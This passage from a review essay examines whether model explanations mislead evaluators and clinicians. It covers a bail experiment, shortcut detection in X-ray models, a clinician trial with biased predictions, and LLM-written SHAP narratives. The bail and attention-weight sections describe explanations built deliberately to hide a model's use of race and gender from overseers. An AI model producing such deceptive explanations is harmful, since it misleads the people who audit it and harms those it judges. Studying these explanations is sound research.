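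The participants were 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they had some familiarity with it. They first marked the features, out of 37, that they thought a model should use or leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court topped the list to use.

The researchers then built a model that went against both preferences. It used race and gender but ignored previous jail time and missed court dates. One of its rules labelled African American men as risky if they did not pay rent. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in a held-out test set. The experiment treated the model as a black box, but it was a readable list of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out what they thought of it.

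The researchers also made three surrogates, which differed in the features they listed. They told 41 students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and then showed each student either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random. The students answered yes or no to whether they would trust the underlying model "enough to deploy it", and gave their reasons.

| What participants saw | Lists race and gender | Lists jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
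|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and their written reasons were consistent with this. Differences in fidelity can't explain these results, because the three surrogates imitated the model almost equally well and the one with the highest fidelity was trusted least.

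### A mistake about the model

The students who approved the model saw no mention of race in the explanation and concluded that the model did not use race. This was a mistake about what caused the prediction. It did not require a false belief about what causes the outcome, such as the belief that missing one court date makes a person commit another crime.

This may be why the warning did not prevent the mistake. A law student who reads that an explanation is "correlational, not causal" could easily think this is about defendants, and that a missed court date may not cause anyone to flee. The student can accept that and still believe that the model uses exactly the features on the list. A warning that the model might use race even though the list doesn't mention it would have been more useful, but the experiment didn't test that wording. It also had no group without a warning, so the warning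 may have helped a little. In the salary experiment, Tešić and Hahn's note did weaken a misreading, but that misreading was about what raises a salary, not about what the model uses.

The students' conclusion was also fairly natural. The question described the rules as an explanation "generated by state-of-the-art ML", and most people would expect an explanation to mention race if the model used it. The practice of calling a surrogate an explanation after checking only that its predictions match the model's is partly to blame.

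Even a faithful surrogate may not show evaluators what they need to know. If a court replaced the model with the surrogate that won 88% approval, fewer than two defendants in 100 would get a different label. Yet the students' verdicts on the two sets of rules were almost opposite. Those verdicts are consistent if the objection is that a court must not judge people by race, since only one set of rules does so. But if the concern is how many black defendants end up in jail, the list of features is little help. An evaluator would need to see how often the model labels people in each group as risky, and how often it mislabels them.

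### How far the result can be trusted

The groups were very small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not state their sizes, but the percentages roughly fit 1 of 11 people, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, which accounts for 40 of the 41 people. If so, the difference between the model itself and the most trusted surrogate is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001 on an exact test). The size of the effect is much less certain. If eight of nine people approved, the true share who would approve could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The gap between 70% and 88% comes down to one or two people, so the experiment doesn't establish that listing the desired features adds to trust once race and gender are left out.

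Law students know that race is a forbidden ground, but unlike judges, most have probably never set bail or bought software for a court. They also had only the rules to go on, whereas a court could ask for error rates by race or send the model to an outside auditor. The 88% is therefore best read as the effect of an explanation on people who have little other evidence about the model.

The researchers designed the surrogates to mislead, so the experiment shows what a dishonest vendor could do but doesn't show how often an ordinary explanation would have the same effect. A developer who chose a surrogate by fidelity alone would have picked the one that listed race and gender, and nearly everyone who saw it rejected the model. But its lead was only 0.7 percentage points, so a developer who gave up that much fidelity for a shorter or tidier list could have hidden race without meaning to.

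### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

No published study seems to have repeated the bail experiment with judges or practising lawyers. The closest large experiment is in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), which asked 600 laypeople to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of them right and six wrong. One group saw no explanation. LIME highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "students", for a second group, and words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband", for a third.

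The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, which the researchers had chosen so that the models agreed on these 14 biographies. Both explanations were faithful, so they didn't mislead participants about which words the model used. Participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job-related words highlighted and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of the model's recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest.

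The extra overrides did not make the decisions more accurate. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related highlights and 58% with gendered highlights, and the differences could easily be chance. The less participants trusted the model, the more of its recommendations they rejected, and the increase was similar for right and wrong ones. The gendered highlights did make errors more even between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. The gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, while the job-related highlights widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in who was misclassified, since participants had become no better at spotting errors.

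A much smaller study comes closer to the deception in the bail experiment. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The explanations highlighted words according to the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes when the model combines them. Since these weights are part of the model, they are not strictly a post hoc explanation. Three graduate students judged whether gender had influenced each of 50 predictions from each model. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary weights, but for none from two models trained to shift their weights. All three models relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy.

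One of the altered models put nearly all its weight on a single uninformative word. The students gave its highlights the lowest possible score for showing what drove the predictions, but they had still said that gender influenced none of those predictions. With only three participants, this is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that people may take a feature's absence from an explanation as evidence that the model doesn't use it, even when they doubt the explanation.

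Groups may detect deceptive explanations better than individuals do. In *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020), 140 laypeople each judged 25 explanations, some of them deceptive. Individuals were often fooled, but their combined answers were more accurate. A hospital or court committee might get the same benefit if its members write down their own judgements before discussing them. But if they have all learned the same idea of which features are acceptable, they may all make the same mistake.

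### When the listed feature stands in for a forbidden one

An explanation can also identify the right feature without alerting the reader to the problem. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) tested this with 350 laypeople who predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The researchers added an artificial gender or university to real loan records and trained the models on data biased against women. Among the first ten applicants each participant saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

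Some participants saw a model that used gender directly. Others saw one that used the applicant's university, and several of the universities were women's colleges. Charts of how much each feature contributed helped participants recognise the bias when the charts listed gender, but made no significant difference when they listed university. Yet in both cases, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Even participants who noticed the unfairness tended to accept it, perhaps because the chart gave them a reason for each rejection.

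After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased. In the groups without charts, this alone did not change how fair participants thought the university model was. Participants recognised the unfairness when they also learned which universities were linked to women. In the bail experiment, the approved surrogate may similarly have used features such as home ownership or previous arrests as partial proxies for race. To notice this, a reader would need to know how those features were distributed among defendants, which the rules do not show.

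Explanations designed to address fairness may do somewhat better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on fairness criteria in parole decisions and found that they improved the decisions slightly, but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily. It also warns that the designer's choice of criterion is likely to influence what people decide.

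### Letting the expert ask about race

The six law students who did not take part in the main bail experiment tried an interactive version, in which they could explore several surrogates instead of receiving a fixed one. For example, they could ask how the model made predictions for defendants of different races and receive a set of rules for each group. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself.

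This is promising, but six people are far too few to estimate how well the method works. The true share who would trust the model could be below 1% or above 60%. The answers also need careful interpretation, because separate rules for black and white defendants describe how the model's predictions differ between the groups. Those predictions could differ even if the model ignored race, since the groups may differ in income or criminal record. As in the example with x1 and x2, we can't tell which feature the model uses just because an explanation matches its predictions.

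Race was also an obvious feature to ask about, because the students had already named it as one the model should not use, and courts know it can be a problem. A radiologist checking a new X-ray model might not think to ask about a metal token, a scanner or a blurred background.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To recreate this situation, the researchers planted shortcuts in their training images. In one data set, for estimating a child's age from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

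They checked that the models had learned the shortcuts by adding the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. They counted a model as relying on the tag if its prediction switched to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases. They also trained sound models, whose predictions switched this way less than 10% of the time when any of the shortcuts was added.

The heatmaps worked fairly well for someone who already suspected the tag. On tagged X-rays, four heatmap methods produced maps that resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for sound models also highlighted the tag, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, although those models did not use it. An engineer who saw such a map could reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

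Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those images, the similarity scores between the sound and faulty models' maps were 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score below 0.4 means that two maps look only weakly alike, so the faulty model's maps often did look different. But the engineer has no sound model to compare with, and the maps can't highlight the tag because it isn't in these images.

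Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a hint about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers. "Concept scores" measure how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, and "training images" are the examples that most influenced a prediction.

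| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Shortcut model, no hint | Shortcut model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's conclusion that the explanations were ineffective for people without the hint is slightly too harsh, because all three kinds lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, and these effects were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. The only median below 3 came from people who had both the hint and the concept scores, and concept scores can't reveal a shortcut unless someone thinks to name it.

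The data scientists in the 2020 study of SHAP and readable models leaned towards deploying a model even when they had noticed suspicious aspects of it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people looking for defective models relied mainly on the predictions, even though they also had attribution maps. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose the better model, but its sample was too small to detect a small benefit.

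### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the work on planted shortcuts, argues that the explanations contain more than people can see in them. Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a machine-learning model, which had to decide from an explanation whether the model being explained relied on a shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the reader model on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

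On images of simple shapes, the reader was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The reader also did well on some images that did not contain the shortcut. For example, on images of the affected class without the planted stripe, the heatmaps revealed the shortcut 90% of the time.

So the explanations contain the information, at least for simple shapes. But the reader had already learned from explanations from 70 models with the same shortcut, each labelled with the correct answer, which in effect gave it the hint. A hospital checking one model for an unknown fault has no such collection, so the result doesn't show that the hospital could find the fault.

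Explanations do help experts find shortcuts when the fault is visible and the experts look at enough cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a project in which radiologists used saliency maps to check whether a COVID-19 model focused on irrelevant marks, such as arrows, side markers and image borders. But the review says that detecting shortcuts with standard explanation tools "remains challenging", especially complex ones. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts have to go through large sets of maps by hand. It also cites studies in which saliency maps stayed almost the same after researchers replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers. Such maps mostly show the edges and shapes in the image, so they can look medically sensible whatever the model has learned.

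Software can do some of the searching for shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods that compare explanations across many images and pick out unusual ones, which may come from images with rulers, hair or watermarks. An expert then decides whether the unusual feature matters medically. This uses the expert's knowledge better than asking whether a single heatmap looks right, because nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance.

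A shortcut is harder to catch when the expert can't see it at all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same researchers found that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used such hidden signs of sex and race. They had to suspect those attributes first, because their method compared the maps for disease with the maps for sex and race. A doctor who looked only at the disease map would have seen highlighted brain tissue, as expected.

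Some researchers now look for shortcuts by testing the model's behaviour as well. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines cases in which a suspicious cue points to the wrong answer. If a classifier of film reviews has learned to treat a famous director's name as a sign of a good review, it will mislabel bad reviews as good more often when they mention the director than when they don't.

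Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained models on a collection of 93,203 chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia. For some models, they used a box to hide the lungs, the part of the image a doctor would need, in both training and testing. These models still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Models trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. For pneumonia and two other conditions, they did close to guessing or worse on the lungs alone.

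Some of this may be because images showing only the lungs are unlike any the model saw in training, and because some conditions are partly visible outside the lungs. Sourget and colleagues also tried the test on photographs of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Models trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78, while models that saw everything except a box around the disc scored 0.44, no better than guessing.

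## Do explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong?

Explanations have so far done little to help clinicians notice a model's mistakes. In a randomised trial with 457 clinicians, biased predictions sharply lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and heatmaps marking irrelevant parts of the X-ray did not restore it. Some studies have found that explanations help, but mostly when the model's advice was right.

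The law students in the bail experiment were judging a model, whereas clinicians at work are judging a patient and have the model's prediction as one piece of evidence alongside symptoms, test results and their own examination. The other evidence gives clinicians more chances to catch an error, but focusing on the patient gives them less reason to think about how the model works.

### A trial with biased models

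A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan ran the trial, which JAMA published in December 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs were not getting enough oxygen into their blood. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causing the respiratory failure. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

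Clinicians diagnosed nine patients: two without help, six with an AI model, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague who was always right. The model gave standard predictions for three patients and biased ones for the other three. It scored each disease from 0 to 100, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap whenever a score reached 50.

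MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biased models, of which each clinician saw one:

- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

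These rules are shortcuts, and the heatmaps contained clues to them. Michael Sjoding, a senior member of the team, told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the heatmap for the heart failure model highlighted body fat. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions low bone density as the irrelevant feature in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the heatmaps therefore had reason to doubt the predictions.

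| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased predictions, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial rules out a full repair, but not the partial repair that the registration's hypothesis predicted. The heatmaps' extra benefit with standard predictions, about 1.5 points, is also small compared with the uncertainty.

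The average drop of 11.3 points understates how much the biased predictions reduced accuracy on the affected diagnosis. In each biased case, only one of the three disease scores came from the biased rule, and the other two were standard. If the whole loss fell on that one diagnosis, accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points (3 × 11.3).

The errors also affected treatment. Clinicians could choose any combination of antibiotics, steroids and diuretics, or none of them. Live Science reports that they chose correctly 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% with biased predictions, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

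The trial was an online survey, so participants couldn't examine a patient or consult a colleague. It also included no radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps more useful. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately made the biases obvious, and a hospital's model could have a much subtler one.

### Judging the model or judging the image

A difference in tasks may explain why Jabbour and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Han and colleagues'. In Han and colleagues' experiment, doctors classified the image themselves and then decided whether to recommend the model. They trusted it much less when its heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the chest. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose a patient. A doctor who would reject a model for relying on body fat may never think about how the model reached its answer while making a diagnosis.

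*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 experiments, supports this reading. It sorted studies of saliency maps by whether the task was about the AI, such as guessing what it would predict or detecting a bias, or about the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. The maps improved performance less often in tasks about the image. When they did help, they tended to help with wrong predictions in tasks about the AI and with correct predictions in tasks about the image.

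Diagnosis is a task about the image, so this evidence suggests that heatmaps help least when the model is wrong. Müller also found that studies often reported no effect or even worse performance, and that the choice of heatmap method mattered surprisingly little. The review covers studies of everyday photographs as well as medical images and did not exclude studies for poor quality, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for what a particular hospital should expect.

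In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 51 studies they found in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods such as heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar examples or named medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile". They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

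### Good explanations for wrong diagnoses

The heatmaps in the Michigan trial marked irrelevant regions, but a wrong prediction can also come with an explanation that looks medically sound. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. Participants saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A model trained on radiology reports generated the written explanations, which linked the suggested finding to visible evidence. Participants believed that a different AI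 model made the suggestions in each set of 20, but the same image classifier made them all.

Three expert radiologists rated from 1 to 7 how clinically correct each explanation was. A clinically correct explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four situations:

| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
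|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Higher-rated explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw the explanations were more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion. This is possible because an explanation can point to a real shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

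Across all cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, because gains in some situations cancelled out losses in others. In the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation was a good guide to whether the suggestion was correct, participants' accuracy was about 77% without an explanation, 79% with heatmaps, 77% with text and 84% with both. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heatmaps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points, which was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

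These figures give a rough idea of how often the quality of a heatmap would have to match the correctness of the suggestion before heatmaps were worth showing. Let s be the share of cases where it does. Heatmaps alone gained about 1.8 points in those cases and lost 4.9 in the rest, so they improve accuracy overall only if

1.8 × s > 4.9 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above 73%. The gain of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance, so the true threshold could be quite different. The researchers also chose the cases to cover the full range of explanation quality, and a hospital might see a different mix.

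Participants had good reason to treat a sensible explanation as a good sign, because wrong suggestions generally came with much less accurate explanations. Explanations misled them in the exceptions to this pattern, which a clinician can't recognise without already knowing the diagnosis.

Written explanations misled participants the most. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. In the misleading cases, text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. Yet 39% of participants ranked the text-only system first, compared with 7% for the heatmap-only system. They also thought the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate.

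### When explanations helped

In one study, an AI system improved neurosurgeons' decisions, but its explanations added little. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. They compared 16 explanation methods and used the one that represented the model most accurately. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

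The model alone was 88.0% accurate, about as accurate as the surgeons who used it. If the heatmaps had helped the surgeons spot the model's mistakes, they should have been more accurate than the model. But the model got only about 12% of scans wrong, so each surgeon had few mistakes to catch.

Other studies have found clearer benefits, but under easier conditions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaube and others in which visual explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays. The title of that earlier work also refers to "correct explainable AI advice".

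When all the advice is correct, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often will improve their accuracy. A study that includes only correct advice therefore can't show whether explanations also make clinicians follow wrong advice more often. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with the AI from 80% to 90% on yes-or-no decisions, whether or not the AI is right. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 90% on the cases the AI gets right, but fall from 20% to 10% on the cases it gets wrong.

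Such studies are still useful because clinicians sometimes ignore good advice, and if a model is rarely wrong, an explanation that persuades them to accept its advice could help more patients than it harms. Kayser and colleagues got their best result with heatmaps and text together, and this result included cases where the explanation helped participants reject a wrong suggestion. But a hospital that relies on explanations to catch a model's errors needs evidence from cases where the model is wrong.

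### Is causal misreading to blame?

None of these experiments measured whether clinicians read an explanation as showing what causes a disease. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians for the cause of each patient's respiratory failure, but a wrong answer doesn't show how the clinician interpreted the heatmap.

Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points even among clinicians who saw no heatmap. Those clinicians had no explanation to misread, so misreading can't have caused the loss. At most, it could explain why heatmaps didn't reverse the loss.

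Obesity raises the risk of heart failure, and old age raises the risk of pneumonia. A clinician who saw body fat highlighted might therefore have thought the model was using a real risk factor, when it was giving a high score to every patient above a certain weight. The familiar medical link would have made the model look sound, as with the sepsis chart.

No doctor thinks an image filter causes lung disease, so if causal misreading was the problem, the heatmaps should have helped more with the COPD model than with the other two. The registration lists accuracy for each disease as a separate outcome, so the trial may already contain the data to test this. The test would be rough, because the effect of a filter may be harder to recognise on a heatmap than body fat.

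#### Deference to the prediction

The simplest explanation is automation bias, in which clinicians saw a high score and followed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

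Experts with a low opinion of AI advice may still be misled by it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier research in which experts could think less of an AI system's advice than non-experts did and still make about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

Deference fits the Michigan result well, since the prediction alone caused most of the harm. But deference can't be the only cause. If clinicians simply followed the AI, the quality of an explanation would make no difference, and in Kayser and colleagues' study it did.

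#### Lack of time

Clinicians may not study the explanation long enough to notice a problem. An editorial on the Michigan trial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, warned that time pressure would probably worsen automation bias in practice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model, and says participants may have rushed its questionnaire.

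Kayser and colleagues found that decisions took 36.0 seconds on average without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, and 43.1 with a heatmap and text. The extra 3.6 seconds with a heatmap is enough time to see which area is highlighted, but perhaps not to consider why. Participants also took no longer over poor explanations than over good ones, so a poor explanation apparently didn't prompt a closer look, although nothing in the study suggests that they were short of time.

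#### Not understanding the heatmap

Some clinicians may have looked at the heatmap without realising what it meant. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A coloured patch over soft tissue could look like a technical flaw or an imprecise way of marking the lungs. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 66.7% of the participants didn't know that an AI model could be systematically biased against groups of patients, so they had little reason to read a highlighted area of fat as a sign of bias.

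This is probably the strongest alternative to causal misreading as an explanation for why the heatmaps didn't help. It assumes only that clinicians lack knowledge about models, not that they hold a false belief about heart failure. But the two explanations can also combine, since a clinician who is unsure what a heatmap shows may use medical knowledge to interpret it.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

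Changing one condition at a time would help distinguish the four accounts, because they predict different results. The table shows whether, under each account, each change should make clinicians better at rejecting a wrong prediction that comes with a faithful heatmap.

| Why clinicians accept the wrong prediction | More time | A lesson in reading heatmaps | A shortcut with no medical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
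| They defer to the prediction | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| They lack time | Improvement | Little effect | Little effect |
| They don't understand the heatmap | Little effect | Improvement | Little effect |
| They take the marked feature for a cause of the illness | Little effect | Improvement only if the lesson separates the model from the patient | Improvement |

Real clinicians will not fit neatly into one row, so an experiment should vary all three conditions and compare the sizes of the effects.

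Researchers can also keep the prediction the same and change only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which doctors chose insulin doses for ten cases. For each case, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommended dose, and finally saw that dose with a faulty explanation. The researchers had made the explanation by shuffling the features and their contributions, so that one feature's contribution appeared next to another feature. The doctors did not know that the explanations were faulty.

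Comparing shuffled explanations with genuine ones can show whether doctors use the content at all. If an explanation only makes the dose look more scientific, shuffling it should change nothing. But experts had excluded any faulty explanation that might fit a rare but plausible patient, so the test covers explanations that a doctor has a good chance of recognising as nonsense. It doesn't cover the more dangerous kind that is wrong but sounds right. The researchers also scored the benefit to doctors by combining the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who kept the right dose but felt less sure could lower the score, so accuracy and confidence should be reported separately.

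Eye tracking can show whether clinicians look at an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They could review the patient's data and examine a mannequin before prescribing fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the next hour. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. A doctor who follows an unsafe recommendation without looking at the explanation can't have misread it. If the doctor studies the explanation first, they may have misread it, or understood it and deferred to the AI anyway.

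To tell those two apart, researchers have to ask doctors what they believe. Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment is a useful template because participants answered separate questions about prediction and action, and one group saw no explanation. A clinical version could randomly assign doctors to see a prediction with or without an explanation, then ask them three questions. Would the model's score change if someone edited the recorded value of the top feature? Would the patient's risk change if a treatment changed the feature itself? Would the doctor use this model for the next hundred patients?

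If explanations lead doctors to read correlations as causes, doctors who see them should give higher answers to the question about treatment, even for features that treatment can't usefully change. If this misreading also makes them trust the model too much, the same doctors should be more willing to use a faulty model and more likely to follow its wrong predictions. The questions might make doctors more careful, so the researchers should ask them only after the doctors have finished all their diagnoses.

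## Do explanations put into words, now often by language models, make the misreading worse?

Readers have to infer a cause from a bar chart, but a written explanation can state one outright. Developers now often have a language model turn attribution scores into text, and the text can contain causal claims that the scores don't support. Nobody seems to have measured whether this gives readers more false beliefs about causes. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether text makes people follow the AI more. It does for laypeople, even when the AI is wrong, but the results for doctors are mixed.

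### From scores to a paragraph

Most people find SHAP scores hard to read, and some of them have a legal right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act gives that right to anyone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual way of writing such explanations:

1. A trained model makes a prediction, such as a 70% chance that an applicant is a bad credit risk.
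2. Software computes the SHAP scores and ranks them by size, ignoring the sign.
3. The top few scores go into a prompt, along with the applicant's details, a description of the data and a note on what SHAP scores mean.
4. A language model writes the paragraph.

The language model never sees how the prediction model works. It has only the prompt and whatever it learned from its own training.

Suppose it receives the scores from the invented sepsis chart. A plain description would be:

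> The model predicts a 45% risk, compared with an average of 10%. Low blood pressure added 20 points to the prediction, high lactate added 10, an antibiotic order added 8, and age subtracted 3.

A narrative might be:

> This patient is at high risk of sepsis. Falling blood pressure has deprived the organs of oxygen, which has raised the lactate, and doctors have had to start antibiotics. The patient's age gives some protection.

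The main causal claim is in the phrase "which has driven up". SHAP gives each feature one number, which doesn't describe that feature's effect on any other feature. The bars would be the same if the infection had lowered the pressure and raised the lactate separately, as long as the hospital's records looked the same. "Falling" describes a single reading as a trend, and "gives some protection" describes a negative score as a benefit, although the model might only be using age to correct another reading.

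The antibiotic order is the most worrying part. Its bar on the chart might prompt a doctor to ask why an early-warning model relies on a decision that doctors have already made. In the narrative, the order is just the next event. A doctor would find little to object to, because the narrative is medically sound: poor circulation does raise lactate.

### Causes as a mark of quality

Some researchers want explanations to include causes. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, list cause and effect as one of four properties of a good narrative, along with continuous structure, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. They argue that a list of contributions shows readers what influenced a prediction but not why it happened, so readers have to work out the story themselves. They also cite research that treats narrative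 as a basic way people reason and understand.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Martens and others in which 93% of general users found SHAP narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone. The narratives also tended to improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, as measured by a test as well as by their own ratings. This is a point in favour of narratives, because someone who can't read a SHAP chart may learn nothing from it.

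Cedro and Martens support the case for causal explanations by quoting an older account of explanation. According to that account, listing earlier events explains an outcome only if they were causally relevant to it. But that requirement counts against many SHAP narratives, because attribution scores alone can't show what caused an outcome.

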